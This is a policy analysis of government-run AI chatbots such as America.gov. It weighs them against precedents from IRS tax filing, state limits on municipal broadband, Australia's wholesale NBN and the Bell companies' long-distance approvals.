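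The work behind a chatbot may also become the bottleneck. FedScoop's *For America.gov, the front door is only as good as the back office* gives the example of requests for government records. Agencies received a record 1.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year, up 13.7 percent, while the main agencies' full-time staff handling them fell by 16 percent and their backlogs grew by 27 percent. A better chatbot would probably generate more requests without processing any of them, whether the government or a contractor ran it.

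If a public service falls behind, its users can leave for a private one, and the main loss is the money taxpayers spent on it. That is a good reason for a legislature to review such services every year or two, but it hardly justifies forbidding them in advance unless a mediocre free service would drive better ones out of business. South Korea, where 23 million people already use ChatGPT, will be a useful test.

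### Influence over answers

On its first day, America.gov was asked about fraud in the 2020 election. It replied that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome, contradicting the president who had just unveiled it. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reports that the next day it answered the same question by saying that it didn't provide political commentary.

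The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* treats this as deliberate and gives other examples. In one, the chatbot cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance under the president's budget law, and a day later declined to estimate the effects of legislation. That refusal is more troubling than the one about 2020, because people deciding whether to rely on a health programme have a practical reason to ask.

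The evidence for deliberate censorship is weaker than the headline suggests. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) found that her colleagues in different places got different answers on the same morning, and that she was getting the original answers again by the end of the day. The chatbot refused to answer one reporter's question about Joe Biden's inflation record on a day when it gave the news agency AFP a full answer. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question on the borderline of what counts as political could be answered or refused by chance. The site also uses two models, which may handle such questions differently, and it stores some answers for up to two hours.

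The repeated phrase about political commentary suggests that someone wrote an instruction on the subject. But nobody outside the government can tell who wrote it, when, or whether anyone changed it after the launch, and the GSA didn't immediately respond when Lotz asked about the chatbot's guardrails. Publishing the instructions, with a dated record of every change, would answer most of these questions. The idea is practical, since Musk's xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in 2025 after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Published instructions wouldn't reveal biases from a model's training, but officials who rent a model have less control over those anyway.

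Officials can also change the sources a chatbot relies on. Moynihan found America.gov basically reliable and didn't see it repeating the president's talking points. But when another professor asked it whether vaccines cause autism, the answer wasn't useful, because the federal health agency it relied on had changed its website. A private chatbot that relied on official sources would give the same bad answer, so barring the government from running chatbots wouldn't stop officials from misleading people through them.

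An American who objects to a government chatbot's politics would get little help from the courts. Courts would probably treat the chatbot's output as government speech, and the First Amendment doesn't require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself, a doctrine the Supreme Court applied in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009). Congress could require the chatbot to be accurate, or put it under a board that the president can't easily dismiss, as many democracies have done with public broadcasters.

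The danger of this influence depends on the alternatives. Thierer quotes Greg Lukianoff, who leads a free-speech organisation, on the danger of "a government monopoly on advanced AI", but a public option is not a monopoly. People who distrust America.gov can ask Claude or ChatGPT who won the 2020 election. Thierer's own examples from broadcasting also show that officials can influence a service without operating it. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has threatened television stations' licences over programmes he disliked. A company that depends on government contracts, or on permission to release its next model, could be as easy to pressure.

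### What officials can learn about users

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and family troubles. Under America.gov's privacy policy, according to Engadget, the site doesn't keep messages or search histories, use a person's precise location or require an account. That is strong protection as long as the chatbot only provides information and the government follows its policy.

Applications are harder to keep private. To renew a passport through the chatbot, users will have to prove who they are through Login.gov, the government's sign-on service. A month before the launch, Vought (2026) told agencies in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* to expand its use. Once people use one account for every agency, the government could in principle connect a question about depression with an application for a federal job.

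A person whose application goes wrong needs a record of what the assistant did, so deleting everything isn't a solution. Nik Kairinos, whose company tests AI services for threats, told TechRadar that the standard of evidence has to be far higher for a system that acts for citizens than for one that only answers questions. The government could keep the record of each application and delete the rest of the conversation. It could also let people ask general questions without signing in, as they can now.

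Private operation doesn't guarantee better privacy. South Korea's ministry expects the companies in AI for All to find ways to make money from the service, and has suggested, for example, using the data in users' prompts. A South Korean who asks about unemployment benefit may therefore reveal more to advertisers than an American who asks America.gov. Someone who mainly fears the state might still prefer the private service, since an advertiser can't refuse a passport or begin a criminal investigation. But the companies will also connect their agents to government systems, so users may share information with both advertisers and the state.

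### General laws against state competition

Many governments already have general rules against competing with private business, in addition to laws on single industries, such as the American state statutes on municipal broadband. None of the main general rules would clearly forbid the three services described here.

The oldest American federal policy on this question dates from 1955 and is now in the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-76. Under it, agencies should rely on the private sector for commercial services and keep "inherently governmental" work for public employees. Answering routine questions is probably commercial, while deciding who gets a passport is plainly governmental. At most, the circular would therefore lead the GSA to hire a contractor to run America.gov, and the public would still get a free federal chatbot. Even that is unlikely, because since about 2009 Congress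 has blocked the competitions the circular relies on.

Another federal rule, section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, covers research centres, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, that the government funds but outside organisations usually manage. These centres may not use their privileged access to government information and facilities to compete with private companies. They can work for agencies other than their sponsor only when the private sector can't do the job. If an agency wanted a chatbot that OpenAI or Google could supply, Livermore would have to decline the work. The rule doesn't apply to the GSA, which is an ordinary agency.

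Iowa's law is broader. Chapter 23A of the Iowa Code forbids state agencies and local governments to sell, deliver or distribute goods or services to the public that private enterprise also offers. A city that gave its residents a general AI assistant would seem to break that rule, even if the assistant were free. But the ban doesn't apply if a statute, rule, ordinance or regulation specifically authorises the service. The city council could pass such an ordinance, so in practice the law requires a public decision before the city enters the market. Public universities can get exemptions for services related to their educational mission, which would probably cover a chatbot for students.

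South Korea's Software Promotion Act requires a public body planning a software project to assess in advance how it would affect the private market. The rule grew out of complaints that agencies were building programs and giving them away when companies already sold similar ones. A chatbot built by the ministry would clearly call for such an assessment. The case for assessing AI for All is less clear because private consortia own and run the services, although the three unsuccessful applicants now face competitors with free GPUs.

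The OECD's recommendation isn't binding, but it is the only one of these rules that deals directly with such subsidies. Following it would mean paying the AI for All consortia no more than it costs them to serve the public, and publishing the amounts. It would also mean giving other hosts access to Apertus on terms similar to Swisscom's, which the universities have already done by letting anyone download the model.

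### The tax agency's promise not to compete

The closest American precedent for barring a public body from an online service was the contract behind the Free File programme. In 2002 the IRS promised a group of tax-software companies that it wouldn't offer its own free online service for preparing and filing returns. In exchange, the companies agreed to serve at least 60 percent of taxpayers for free, a share that later rose to 70 percent.

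The companies met the literal terms of the agreement, but few people benefited. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that only 2.4 percent of the 104 million eligible taxpayers used Free File in 2019, and that more than 14 million others may have paid for help they could have had for free. That year the news organisation ProPublica reported that Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and H&R Block had added code to hide their Free File pages from search engines. The companies earned money only when people missed the free version, and the IRS could not threaten to replace them because it had promised not to. The IRS withdrew that promise in December 2019 and banned the companies from hiding their free pages.

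The IRS then built its own service, Direct File. It opened as a pilot in 12 states in 2024, and 140,803 people used it to file returns. About 90 percent of survey respondents rated it excellent or above average, though people with complicated taxes couldn't use it. It expanded to 25 states in 2025 and handled 296,531 returns. In November 2025 the Trump administration told the states it wouldn't be available in 2026.

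Officials justified closing Direct File partly by its cost. The IRS put the pilot at $24.6 million, or about $175 per return, and the average was still about $138 in 2025. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of a permanent service, because most of the money went on building it. Operations accounted for only $2.4 million of the pilot's cost, or $17 per return. If the remaining $22.2 million had been spread over 2 million users, the average cost, including operations, would have been about $28. But after two seasons Direct File had far fewer than 2 million users, and its critics could reasonably doubt that it would ever reach that number.

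Free File still operates, and for the 2026 season it offered free guided software to taxpayers with incomes of up to $89,000, according to the IRS's *Free options and resources for preparing and filing taxes in 2026* (2026). The order that created America.gov exempts IRS tax filing, so the government's new assistant will help people apply for passports and Medicare but doesn't have to offer tax filing, the service that software companies have defended since 2002.

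A legislature that wanted to keep public bodies out of AI services could copy this bargain and require free private access in return. It would need to measure how many people used the free service and let the government enter the market if the number stayed low. A permanent bar would remove that threat, and companies hid their free pages during the years when the IRS had given it up. Leaving the matter to agencies has the drawback of being unstable. The IRS changed its position in 2019 and again in 2025, and each change disrupted somebody's investment.

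## Evidence from limits on publicly owned broadband

State statutes, some dating from the 1990s, restrict American cities from offering broadband, whereas the IRS stayed out of tax software because of a contract. These statutes are the closest tested example of a bar on public AI services, since they stop public bodies from selling a digital service to households and most have exceptions. Many cities have built networks anyway, so researchers can compare places with and without them.

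### Sixteen states and their methods

Gonsalves (2024) counted 16 states with laws limiting publicly owned broadband in *The State of State Preemption*. He writes for an advocacy group that supports community-owned networks, but *Gig City* (HR NEWS, 2026) gave the same number in November 2026, and that newsletter article, about the network in Chattanooga, Tennessee, is more sceptical.

The number of states that restrict public broadband depends on what counts as a restriction. Keller and Heckman, a law firm that advises cities, lists 20 states in *State Restrictions on Community Broadband Initiatives and Public-Private Partnerships* (2021). The list includes Georgia, which restricts only municipal cable television, and three states that Gonsalves treats as having rolled back their laws. It leaves out Colorado, where a city then needed a majority vote of its residents to offer broadband, because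 more than 140 communities there had already won such a vote.

Most of the 16 states combine several methods.

| Method | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The city may not sell the service | Nebraska; Nevada, for cities of 25,000 people or more |
| First refusal | Private companies must first fail to offer the service or decline to | Pennsylvania, Michigan, Montana |
| Referendum | Voters must approve | Louisiana, North Carolina, Tennessee |
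| Imputed costs | The city must price as if it paid a private company's taxes and other costs | Louisiana, South Carolina, Virginia, Wisconsin |
| Financial test | The city must show that the network will soon cover its costs | Florida, within four years |
| Territorial limit | The city may serve only its own area | Alabama, Tennessee |
| Wholesale preference | The city may supply other sellers more easily than households | Utah; Nebraska, for the spare fibre of public power companies |

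Nebraska has the plainest ban. Counsel Stack's *Nebraska Statutes § 86-594* states that a public body that isn't a power supplier "shall not provide on a retail or wholesale basis any broadband services". Public power companies may not sell to households either, but they may lease out dark fibre (cable without the equipment that sends data through it) if they charge at least as much as the established telephone companies do. Another section, printed in Justia's *2023 Nebraska Revised Statutes* (2023), lets any public body run a network for its own use.

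These exceptions reflect who negotiated them. The Omaha World-Herald (2005) reported that the public power companies and telecom firms such as Qwest and Cox had negotiated a compromise that included the ban on everyone else. Lincoln, the state capital, later found a gap in the law. It leases out conduit, the empty pipe that private companies run their cables through.

Missouri's ban looks just as strict but exempts "Internet-type services". Under the text in the Missouri House of Representatives' *SCS HB 1402*, "No political subdivision of this state shall provide or offer for sale" a telecommunications service, whether to the public or to other telecom companies. Cities can still offer internet access, the service that people now want most. North Kansas City's network uses the exemption to give every resident free fibre internet.

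North Carolina allows city broadband, but under conditions that have worked almost like a ban. Under a 2011 law, a city that wants to charge for broadband must hold a referendum, add imputed costs to its prices and show commercially sensitive information to its competitors. In 2018 the legislature also required a city leasing out parts of its network to offer similar providers comparable terms, and specified that the lease "shall not be used to subsidize the provision of competitive service". According to Gonsalves, no city has built a new network since the 2011 law took effect.

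First-refusal laws give private companies the most direct control. A Pennsylvania city must ask the local telephone company for the speed it wants. If the company agrees within two months, it has 14 months from the request to deliver, and the city can't offer the service itself. Only speed counts, so if the company promises a fast enough connection for $120 a month, the city can't go ahead even if residents complain about the price. In Montana, a city can sell internet service only where no private provider does, or where none offers a comparably advanced service. If a private company arrives later, the city must tell its subscribers.

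Financial tests can block networks that would eventually pay for themselves. Suppose a city borrows $30 million at 4 percent over 20 years and owes about $2.2 million a year. If each customer brings in $300 a year more than the cost of serving them, the city needs about 7,360 customers to cover its debt payments. At 1,500 new customers a year, it would reach that number in the fifth year, but Florida requires a plan that covers these payments within four years.

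Keller and Heckman call imputed costs "phantom costs" and a form of price fixing. But cities do have tax and borrowing advantages, and competitive neutrality would require them to account for those. The stronger complaint is that several statutes don't define the costs, so a cable company can sue over whatever figure the city chooses. A city that expects years of litigation may never offer broadband.

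Territorial limits hinder the growth of good networks more than the opening of new ones. Chattanooga's public electricity company, EPB, may sell internet service only where it sells electricity. Opelika, in Alabama, can't spread its fixed costs over customers in neighbouring towns. But Tennessee's rule still allows retail service. Lenoir City's utility built a fibre ring in 2016 to monitor its power grid and by 2019 was considering leasing the spare capacity to private companies. It decided to serve households itself after a study found widespread dissatisfaction with the private providers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lenoir City Public Utility Makes Speedy Progress On Tennessee Fiber Build*. Nebraska's law would have stopped the utility at or near the leasing stage.

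### Why the cities lost in court

Congress seemed to have outlawed such restrictions in 1996. The Justice Department's *FCC v. Missouri Municipal League* (2003) recounts that for most of the twentieth century, states had typically given one company an exclusive right to provide local telephone service. Section 253 of the Telecommunications Act forbade states to prohibit "any entity" from providing telecommunications, and Missouri's cities argued that "any entity" included cities.

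The Supreme Court rejected the cities' reading of "any entity" by eight votes to one in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). Justice David Souter's opinion explained that cities get their powers from their states, so it would be awkward for federal law to intervene between them. Even if Congress removed a state's ban, a city couldn't sell telephone service without a charter that allowed it and money to build with, and the state could withhold both. The cities' reading would also have treated states unequally. A state that had once authorised municipal telephone companies could never repeal the authorisation, because the repeal would count as a prohibition, while a state that had never authorised them could keep its cities out for ever. The Court thought Congress would have to say clearly that it wanted such results, and "any entity" wasn't clear enough.

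A decade later, Chattanooga and the city of Wilson, North Carolina, asked the FCC to use section 706 of the same act to override their states' laws. That section directs the commission to encourage broadband by removing barriers to investment. The FCC agreed in February 2015, finding that North Carolina's conditions, taken together, raised the cost of building networks and delayed them. *FCC Preemption of State Restrictions on Government-owned Broadband Networks*, an article published by the conservative Federalist Society, called the order "an affront to federalism".

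In *Tennessee v. FCC* (2016), the Sixth Circuit overturned the order. It held that section 706 didn't clearly authorise the commission to override a state's limits on its cities, much as the Supreme Court had held for section 253. The judges didn't dispute the FCC's findings about the harm.

Federal money hasn't done much to change the states' restrictions either. The 2021 infrastructure law set aside about $42 billion for new networks and told states that take the money to ensure cities and other non-traditional providers can participate. *Regulatory Conflicts Between BEAD Funding and State Preemption Statutes Restricting Municipal Broadband* points out that the state restrictions often directly contradict that programme. According to Gonsalves, federal officials have still given the restrictive states their share.

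### Repeals since 2021

Changes have come from state legislatures instead. *Five Year Review* (Bauer and Herpolsheimer, 2025) tracked state laws that override local governments in more than ten policy areas from 2019 to 2024. Broadband was one of only two areas in which the number of states with such laws fell.

The pandemic helped loosen these limits by moving work and school online. Arkansas removed most of its restrictions in 2021. Washington's legislature passed two conflicting bills that year, one allowing public retail service almost anywhere and the other only in areas without fast connections. The governor signed both at the same time, and a court left it to the secretary of state to decide which came last.

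Colorado repealed its referendum requirement in 2023, and Minnesota repealed its own in May 2024. For decades, Minnesota cities had needed 65 percent of the vote to build a telephone exchange where one already existed. The number of restrictive states hasn't changed since. Montana's House initially approved a full repeal by a wide margin in 2021 but voted it down days later, according to Montana Public Radio's *Lawmakers Reject Local Broadband Utility Bill* (2021). In 2025 the state passed a much smaller change. The Montana Legislature's *HB 650* (2025) adds broadband to the projects that certain public bonds can pay for, but only in areas with poor or no service, and only from 2028.

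Colorado's 2023 repeal makes a poor before-and-after comparison because the communities most interested in public broadband had already held their votes. Longmont approved its network in 2011, and by February 2025 about two-thirds of the city's homes and businesses used it. So Colorado's best-known successes happened under the old law, and any growth after 2023 will come mostly from places that had been less interested or less organised.

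### Whether the restrictions reduced coverage

The most direct evidence on the state laws comes from Whitacre and Gallardo (2020), in *State Broadband Policy*. They combined a database of state policies with data on broadband coverage in American counties from 2012 to 2018, controlling for population and income. Restrictions on municipal and cooperative networks were associated with coverage roughly 3 percentage points lower, while state funding programmes were associated with higher coverage, by a somewhat smaller amount.

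Three percentage points would be a large effect for laws that only remove one kind of supplier, equal to 3,000 more people with access to broadband in a county of 100,000. But few states changed their restrictions between 2012 and 2018, so the estimate depends mainly on comparing restrictive states with other states. These differ in ways that population and income don't capture, such as mountains and scattered houses, which make cables expensive. A state where telephone companies have a lot of political influence may also both pass a restrictive law and regulate those companies lightly, and either the law or the light regulation could explain poor coverage.

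The bias could also run the other way. Cities are most likely to demand a public network where private service is bad, and telephone companies are most likely to lobby for a restriction where cities are demanding networks. In a comparison of states, the law would then appear to have caused bad service that actually led to its passage. Comparing counties on either side of a state border would help control for differences in geography and income, but not in state politics.

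Comparisons of the networks themselves have a worse problem, because cities that expected to fail mostly didn't build. The testing company Ookla compared 14 municipal providers with national ones. Community Networks' *Municipal Broadband Leaves Big National ISPs in the Dust, Report Finds* explains that Ookla's analyst chose the 14 because they were among the largest and had the most test results. The comparison can show that big municipal networks are fast, but it couldn't have included networks that went bankrupt or never attracted customers. Critics of public networks have used small samples too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, examined 20 networks and concluded that local governments usually lack the competence and scale to match private companies. Community Networks' *state preemption* reports that the study's author acknowledged that 20 were too few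 to represent the more than 450 nationwide.

### Whether the networks pay for themselves

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has led the main studies of municipal networks' finances. In *Municipal Fiber in the United States*, Yoo and Pfenninger (2017) found 20 fibre projects that reported their broadband accounts separately from their electricity accounts. Between 2010 and 2014, 11 of them spent more cash than they took in. Of the other nine, only two were earning enough to recover their costs within the 30 to 40 years that fibre was likely to last.

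Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger (2022) extended the work to 2019 with 15 projects. None had generated enough cash to stay solvent in the short run without outside money or debt relief, and 13 weren't on track to be solvent in the long run. This is fairly damaging evidence against the claim that a city network will cost taxpayers nothing.

It is weaker evidence that cities shouldn't build networks. Networks lose money while they are still connecting customers, so the first study in particular measured some of them when their finances were weakest. Cash accounts also leave out benefits that the city doesn't collect, such as lower prices at a private competitor. But requiring separate accounts may make the networks look better as well as worse, because both studies leave out cities that keep broadband within their electricity company's books, where a loss can be hidden.

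Supporters most often cite Chattanooga, where EPB began selling gigabit service across its territory in 2010. EPB had 132,658 fibre customers as of its 2025 annual report, and it charges $67.99 a month for gigabit service, slightly less than before 2019. Estimates of the original investment range from $390 million to $396 million. A federal grant to modernise the power grid covered about $111 million of that. Without such a grant, a city copying Chattanooga would have to raise 40 percent more itself than Chattanooga did.

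EPB commissioned Bento Lobo, a finance professor at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, to write two studies of the economic benefits. In the second, Lobo and an EPB economist credit the network and the grid with $5.3 billion in benefits since 2010 and 10,420 jobs. Ford (2026) disputes the jobs figure in *When Narratives Replace Evidence*. Ford is at the Phoenix Center, a think tank, and has long criticized municipal broadband.

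The jobs figure comes from earlier research by Lobo, Alam and Whitacre (2020), who compared Tennessee counties between 2011 and 2015. In counties where fast broadband reached at least half the population, the unemployment rate fell by an average of 0.26 percentage points more than elsewhere. The extra fall was 0.45 points in rural counties and a statistically insignificant 0.07 points in urban ones. Chattanooga is in an urban county, but Lobo's reports for EPB used the 0.26-point average. They also multiplied it by the whole working-age population, although the unemployment rate covers only people who have a job or are looking for one.

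Ford is right about both mistakes. Even taken at face value, the 0.26 percent figure amounts to about 525 jobs at any one time in a county labour force of about 202,000. Reaching 10,420 requires further assumptions, such as adding together each year's jobs.

Ford then made his own estimate by comparing the county with an artificial twin, a weighted mix of other Tennessee counties chosen to closely match its employment before 2011. From 2011 to 2019 the real county had about 3,749 fewer jobs than its twin. A related method gave a small gain. An earlier study by Ford and Richard Seals, which matched similar workers, also found no significant improvement in nine outcomes, including wages and self-employment.

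These results don't rule out the possibility that the network created jobs. Ford's statistics imply a 95 percent range from a loss of about 20,000 jobs to a gain of about 13,000, so his method could not have detected an effect of 525 jobs, or even several thousand. It would probably have detected a very large effect, so the true effect is probably modest, and EPB's claim has no good support. The rural benefit is also doubtful, because it disappeared when Ford re-estimated the Tennessee study with a method that allows for counties getting broadband in different years.

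The case for Chattanooga's network is much stronger on electricity. EPB needed fibre to run switches that detect a fault and route power around it. EPB says these switches have cut the minutes customers spend without power by about 59 percent a year on average. It estimates the savings at $945 million, though another account of the same study gives $631 million. A law that let EPB use fibre for its own grid but forbade it to sell internet service would have preserved most of that benefit. But EPB would have lost the internet revenue that it says keeps electricity rates down. Ford argues instead that electricity customers have subsidised the internet service. Separate accounts can't fully settle this dispute because the two systems were built so closely together.

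### Wholesale-only networks in Utah and Australia

Utah imposes many procedural and accounting requirements on cities that sell broadband directly to households. The law is more lenient toward wholesale networks, so most cities that offer broadband have chosen to run those instead. Two of these wholesale networks had very different results.

Provo borrowed about $39 million to build a network and relied on private companies to sell service over it, but they didn't attract enough customers. After one buyer fell behind on its payments, the city sold the network to Google for $1 in 2013, and residents kept repaying the debt through their utility bills. UTOPIA, a network owned by a group of Utah cities, also struggled at first, and cities that had pledged their sales taxes to its lenders had to pay. It has since recovered. Community Networks reports that UTOPIA passed 70,000 subscribers in 2024,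 with 19 private companies selling service to homes in 21 cities.

Provo couldn't easily fix its main weakness, because it didn't control the companies that dealt with its customers. A city that sells retail service can cut prices or advertise when sales are slow, but a wholesaler depends on other companies to do so. UTOPIA's experience suggests that this risk falls when many sellers use the same network, since the failure of one matters less.

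Australia applied the same rule nationally. Its government founded NBN Co in 2009 to build a national broadband network, and the National Broadband Network Companies Act of 2011 limited it to supplying telecom carriers and service providers, which then sell to the public. Under narrow exceptions, NBN Co may deal directly with transport authorities, road authorities and suppliers of electricity, gas, water, drainage and sewerage to help them manage their own networks. It may not sell content or unrelated goods, and telecommunications law requires it to treat its customers equally. Private companies that built competing fast networks for homes generally had to be wholesalers too, although Australia later let some of them use functional separation instead.

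Retail competition improved under this arrangement. The share of the network's connections held by Telstra, the former monopoly, fell from about half in the late 2010s to roughly 40 percent by the mid-2020s, while newer companies such as Aussie Broadband grew quickly. NBN Co didn't sell to households, so those companies didn't have to worry about it favouring a retail arm.

The Australian government invested A$29.5 billion in NBN Co and lent it another A$19.5 billion, and the company still lost about A$1.1 billion in the year to June 2023. The wholesale rule probably isn't the main reason the network cost so much. A new government changed the design in 2013 from fibre to a mixture that reused old copper and cable lines, and the company later spent billions more replacing much of the copper.

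NBN Co's pricing caused a problem that did come from being a wholesaler. It charged retailers for each connection and for the total bandwidth they bought. Retailers saved money by buying too little bandwidth, so connections slowed in the evening when many people were online. When customers complained, the retailer and NBN Co could each blame the other. In 2023 the competition regulator approved new terms that began phasing out the bandwidth charge. A wholesaler of AI models that charges by the token gives application makers a similar reason to economise, for example by sending a difficult question to a cheaper model without telling the user.

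Around 2019, telecom companies also complained that NBN Co, which was restricted to wholesale, had staff courting large business customers directly and leaving only the final contract to a retailer. A wholesale-only rule for AI would face the same dispute from the start, since banks and hospitals often want to negotiate with whoever runs the model.

### What carries over to AI

The best argument for public broadband applies poorly to AI. Whitacre and Gallardo's result is about coverage, and a city network improves coverage most where no private company will lay a cable. But anyone with an internet connection can already use a private chatbot. The nearest equivalent to an unserved street is a need that private AI services neglect, such as help with a city's own forms or support for a language with few speakers.

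The worst financial risks of public broadband also apply poorly to a city that rents its AI service. If 25,000 residents each get ten 1,000-token replies a day, at $2 per million tokens, the city pays about $15,000 a month and can cancel if people stop using the service. The city in the earlier broadband example owes $2.2 million a year for 20 years whether or not anyone signs up. Yoo's findings are therefore a poor reason to forbid a rented assistant, though they are a good reason for caution if a city wants to build its own data centre, because the chips will be out of date long before fibre would be.

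Some of these rules would work very differently in an AI law. A first-refusal rule like Montana's can let a public body offer broadband in a remote valley, but since ChatGPT is available almost everywhere, the same rule would immediately forbid nearly every public chatbot. The result would depend on how the law defined a comparable service. A definition based only on a benchmark score, as Pennsylvania's is based only on speed, would leave out price, privacy and whether the assistant can file an application.

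A territorial limit would be harder to enforce on a city's AI service than on broadband. EPB can't lay cable outside its area without someone noticing, but anyone can open a city's website. To enforce the limit, the city would have to make people prove where they live before they ask a question, which would reduce their privacy somewhat and do very little to protect private companies.

Imputed costs would be easier to calculate for a rented AI model than for a network, because the city would be invoiced for the model at a price that private companies also pay. The city would mainly have to add staff time and any taxes it avoids. If it ran an open-weight model on computers it had bought for another purpose, the calculation would be as contentious as it is for fibre.

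The court decisions carry over almost completely to AI, because they were about states and cities and had little to do with cables. If Congress declared that no state may prohibit "any entity" from offering AI services, OpenAI could probably use the law to challenge a state ban, but a city probably could not unless the law explicitly named cities. A state would therefore face fewer legal obstacles to barring its cities from offering AI services than to barring developers, who could also invoke the First Amendment.

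Exemptions would be even harder to write for AI than they were for broadband, because AI changes so quickly. In the 1990s, Missouri's legislators meant to keep cities out of telephone service and exempted the internet, which looked like a minor business. A legislature that exempted "search tools" or "information services" from an AI bar might end up exempting nearly everything, or it might write an exemption it considered generous that covered only products people no longer used.

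## The exception for official approval

Some state laws let a city sell broadband if its voters agree. A law on AI services could include a similar exception, with the decision left to a regulator, a court or Congress. Lawmakers would also have to set a test, decide who must prove that an applicant passes it, and say what happens if the approver never answers. A vague test with no deadline can amount to a ban, and treating silence as consent can leave the market almost open.

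### When approval beats a simple rule

Suppose that 20 percent of the organisations that want to enter a market would each do harm worth 100, for example by cutting off rivals. The other 80 percent would each bring benefits worth 30. If the law lets everyone in, the average applicant is worth

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4

A ban is worth 0. An approver that stops 70 percent of the harmful entries and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the good ones does much better:

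0.8 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 15.6

If the approver instead refuses 60 percent of the good entries, the average falls to 3.6, slightly less than with no restriction at all.

Approvers may also come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. An approver close to the applicants approves too many harmful ones, while one close to existing sellers refuses good applicants who would compete with those sellers. The last two rows of the table illustrate capture with invented figures.

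| Policy | Good entries allowed | Harmful entries allowed | Average value per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may enter | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Nobody may enter | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Accurate approver | 90% | 30% | 15.6 |
| Overcautious approver | 40% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Approver that favours applicants | 90% | 80% | 5.6 |
| Approver that favours political allies | 40% | 80% | −6.4 |

Delay does the most damage where products age quickly. If approval takes three months and a good product stays useful for ten years, the wait removes 2.5 percent of the benefit. If the product is ahead of its competitors for only six months, the wait removes half. The accurate approver's score then falls from 15.6 to 4.8, assuming the harm is just as large when it comes later.

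In the example, an applicant nobody has examined is worth 4 on average, which suggests that silence should count as consent. But if more than about 23 percent of applicants were harmful, the average would be negative and silence should count as refusal. The same reasoning applies to the burden of proof when there is little evidence either way. Nobody knows the corresponding percentage for AI developers that sell applications.

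### The Bell companies and long distance

The 1996 Telecommunications Act let the regional Bell companies apply, one state at a time, to sell long-distance service in their own territories. The FCC decided each application after consulting the state's regulator and giving "substantial weight" to the Justice Department's view. *Title 47—Telecommunications § 271* required a company to open its local network to competitors by meeting a 14-item checklist, which included renting out the lines to customers' homes separately from its exchanges. The FCC couldn't add or remove items, but it could approve an application only if it also found that approval was in the public interest.

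The burden of proof was on the company, because the act forbade the FCC to approve an application without making these findings. The FCC had 90 days to decide and had to give reasons. If it missed the deadline, the section did not let the company go ahead. But under the same act, contracts between local competitors took effect if a state regulator failed to rule on them in time.

The FCC's *Section 271 Applications* lists 39 applications. The commission approved 25 and refused five, and the companies withdrew the other nine. All the refusals came in 1997 and 1998. In Michigan, the FCC praised Ameritech's progress but found that it hadn't shown it met every requirement (Adams, 1998, *FCC Denies Ameritech's Long Distance Application, Establishes Road Map for Future Requests*). The first approval, for New York, came in December 1999, nearly four years after the act. The last, for Arizona, came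 in December 2003.

The FCC generally met its 90-day deadline, so most of those years passed while companies prepared applications that could succeed. Withdrawals made the process look faster than it was. SBC withdrew its Texas application on 5 April 2000, filed a new one the same day and won approval on 30 June, nearly six months after it first applied.

Schwartz (1999), in *Conditioning the Bells' Entry Into Long Distance*, defended the wait on behalf of the Justice Department. He argued that once a Bell company had permission, it would lose its main reason to help local competitors and gain a new reason to obstruct them. This was because many customers wanted local and long-distance service from one company, and a Bell company could charge more for that package if nobody else could offer it.

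Unlike the Bell companies, GTE, a large local telephone company, was free to sell long distance without approval. Mini's *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets* examines AT&T's attempts to get access to local networks in 22 states where both GTE and a Bell company operated, plus Hawaii, where only GTE did. AT&T needed an estimated 462 days to reach an approved agreement with a Bell company and 853 days with GTE. GTE also filed premature lawsuits in 17 of its 23 states, while the Bell companies did so in three of their 22. AT&T helped fund the study and supplied data, and it may have pursued the Bell companies harder because their territories were more attractive. But AT&T approached both companies within days of each other in most states, so the approval requirement probably explains much of the difference.

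Customers paid more for long-distance calls because of the delay. *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?*, by Hausman, Leonard and Sidak, compares household bills in New York and Texas, the first two states where the Bell companies gained approval, with bills in Pennsylvania and California. After the companies entered, long-distance bills fell by about 8 percent in New York and 11 percent in Texas relative to the comparison states. The average New York customer's bill fell from $20.03 a month to $18.09, while the same calls in Pennsylvania became only 39 cents cheaper. All three economists had consulted for the Bell companies, and their data cover only the first months of competition.

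They estimated that similar price cuts nationwide would save the average household $25.20 a year on long distance. Across roughly 100 million households, that is about $2.5 billion a year. In *The Costs and Benefits of Long-Distance Entry*, Weisman and Williams (2001) used a theoretical model to estimate the gain from one new competitor at $2.5 billion to $6.2 billion a year.

Weisman and Williams also calculated that, to cancel that gain, a Bell company would have to raise its rivals' costs by 16 percent under one set of assumptions and 84.5 percent under another. They took the average, 50 percent, as a rule of thumb, and saw some support for allowing entry if regulators could detect discrimination on that scale. But regulators who could detect only that much would miss a 30 percent increase, which under the first set of assumptions would leave customers worse off than before the company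 entered.

Local competition grew in the states that gained approval. Between early 1999 and late 2000, the share of New York households in the sample that used a competing local company rose from 3.5 to 17.2 percent, while in Pennsylvania it rose from 5.9 to 7 percent. In *Does allowing the bells to offer InterLATA long-distance service affect entry*, Flaherty found that approved states gained an average of two local competitors. Because the Bell companies had to open their networks to win approval, neither result shows clearly whether their entry or the checklist attracted these competitors. Either way, section 271 seems to have opened local markets faster than a legal duty alone would have, at a cost of billions of dollars in delayed savings.

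The FCC may have become less demanding over time. It granted 18 of the 25 approvals in 2002 and 2003, and Channel Futures' *Rubber-Stamp Review* quotes a critic who thought state reviews were becoming "more summary in nature". But companies often used the same ordering systems across several states, so they had less left to prove in later applications.

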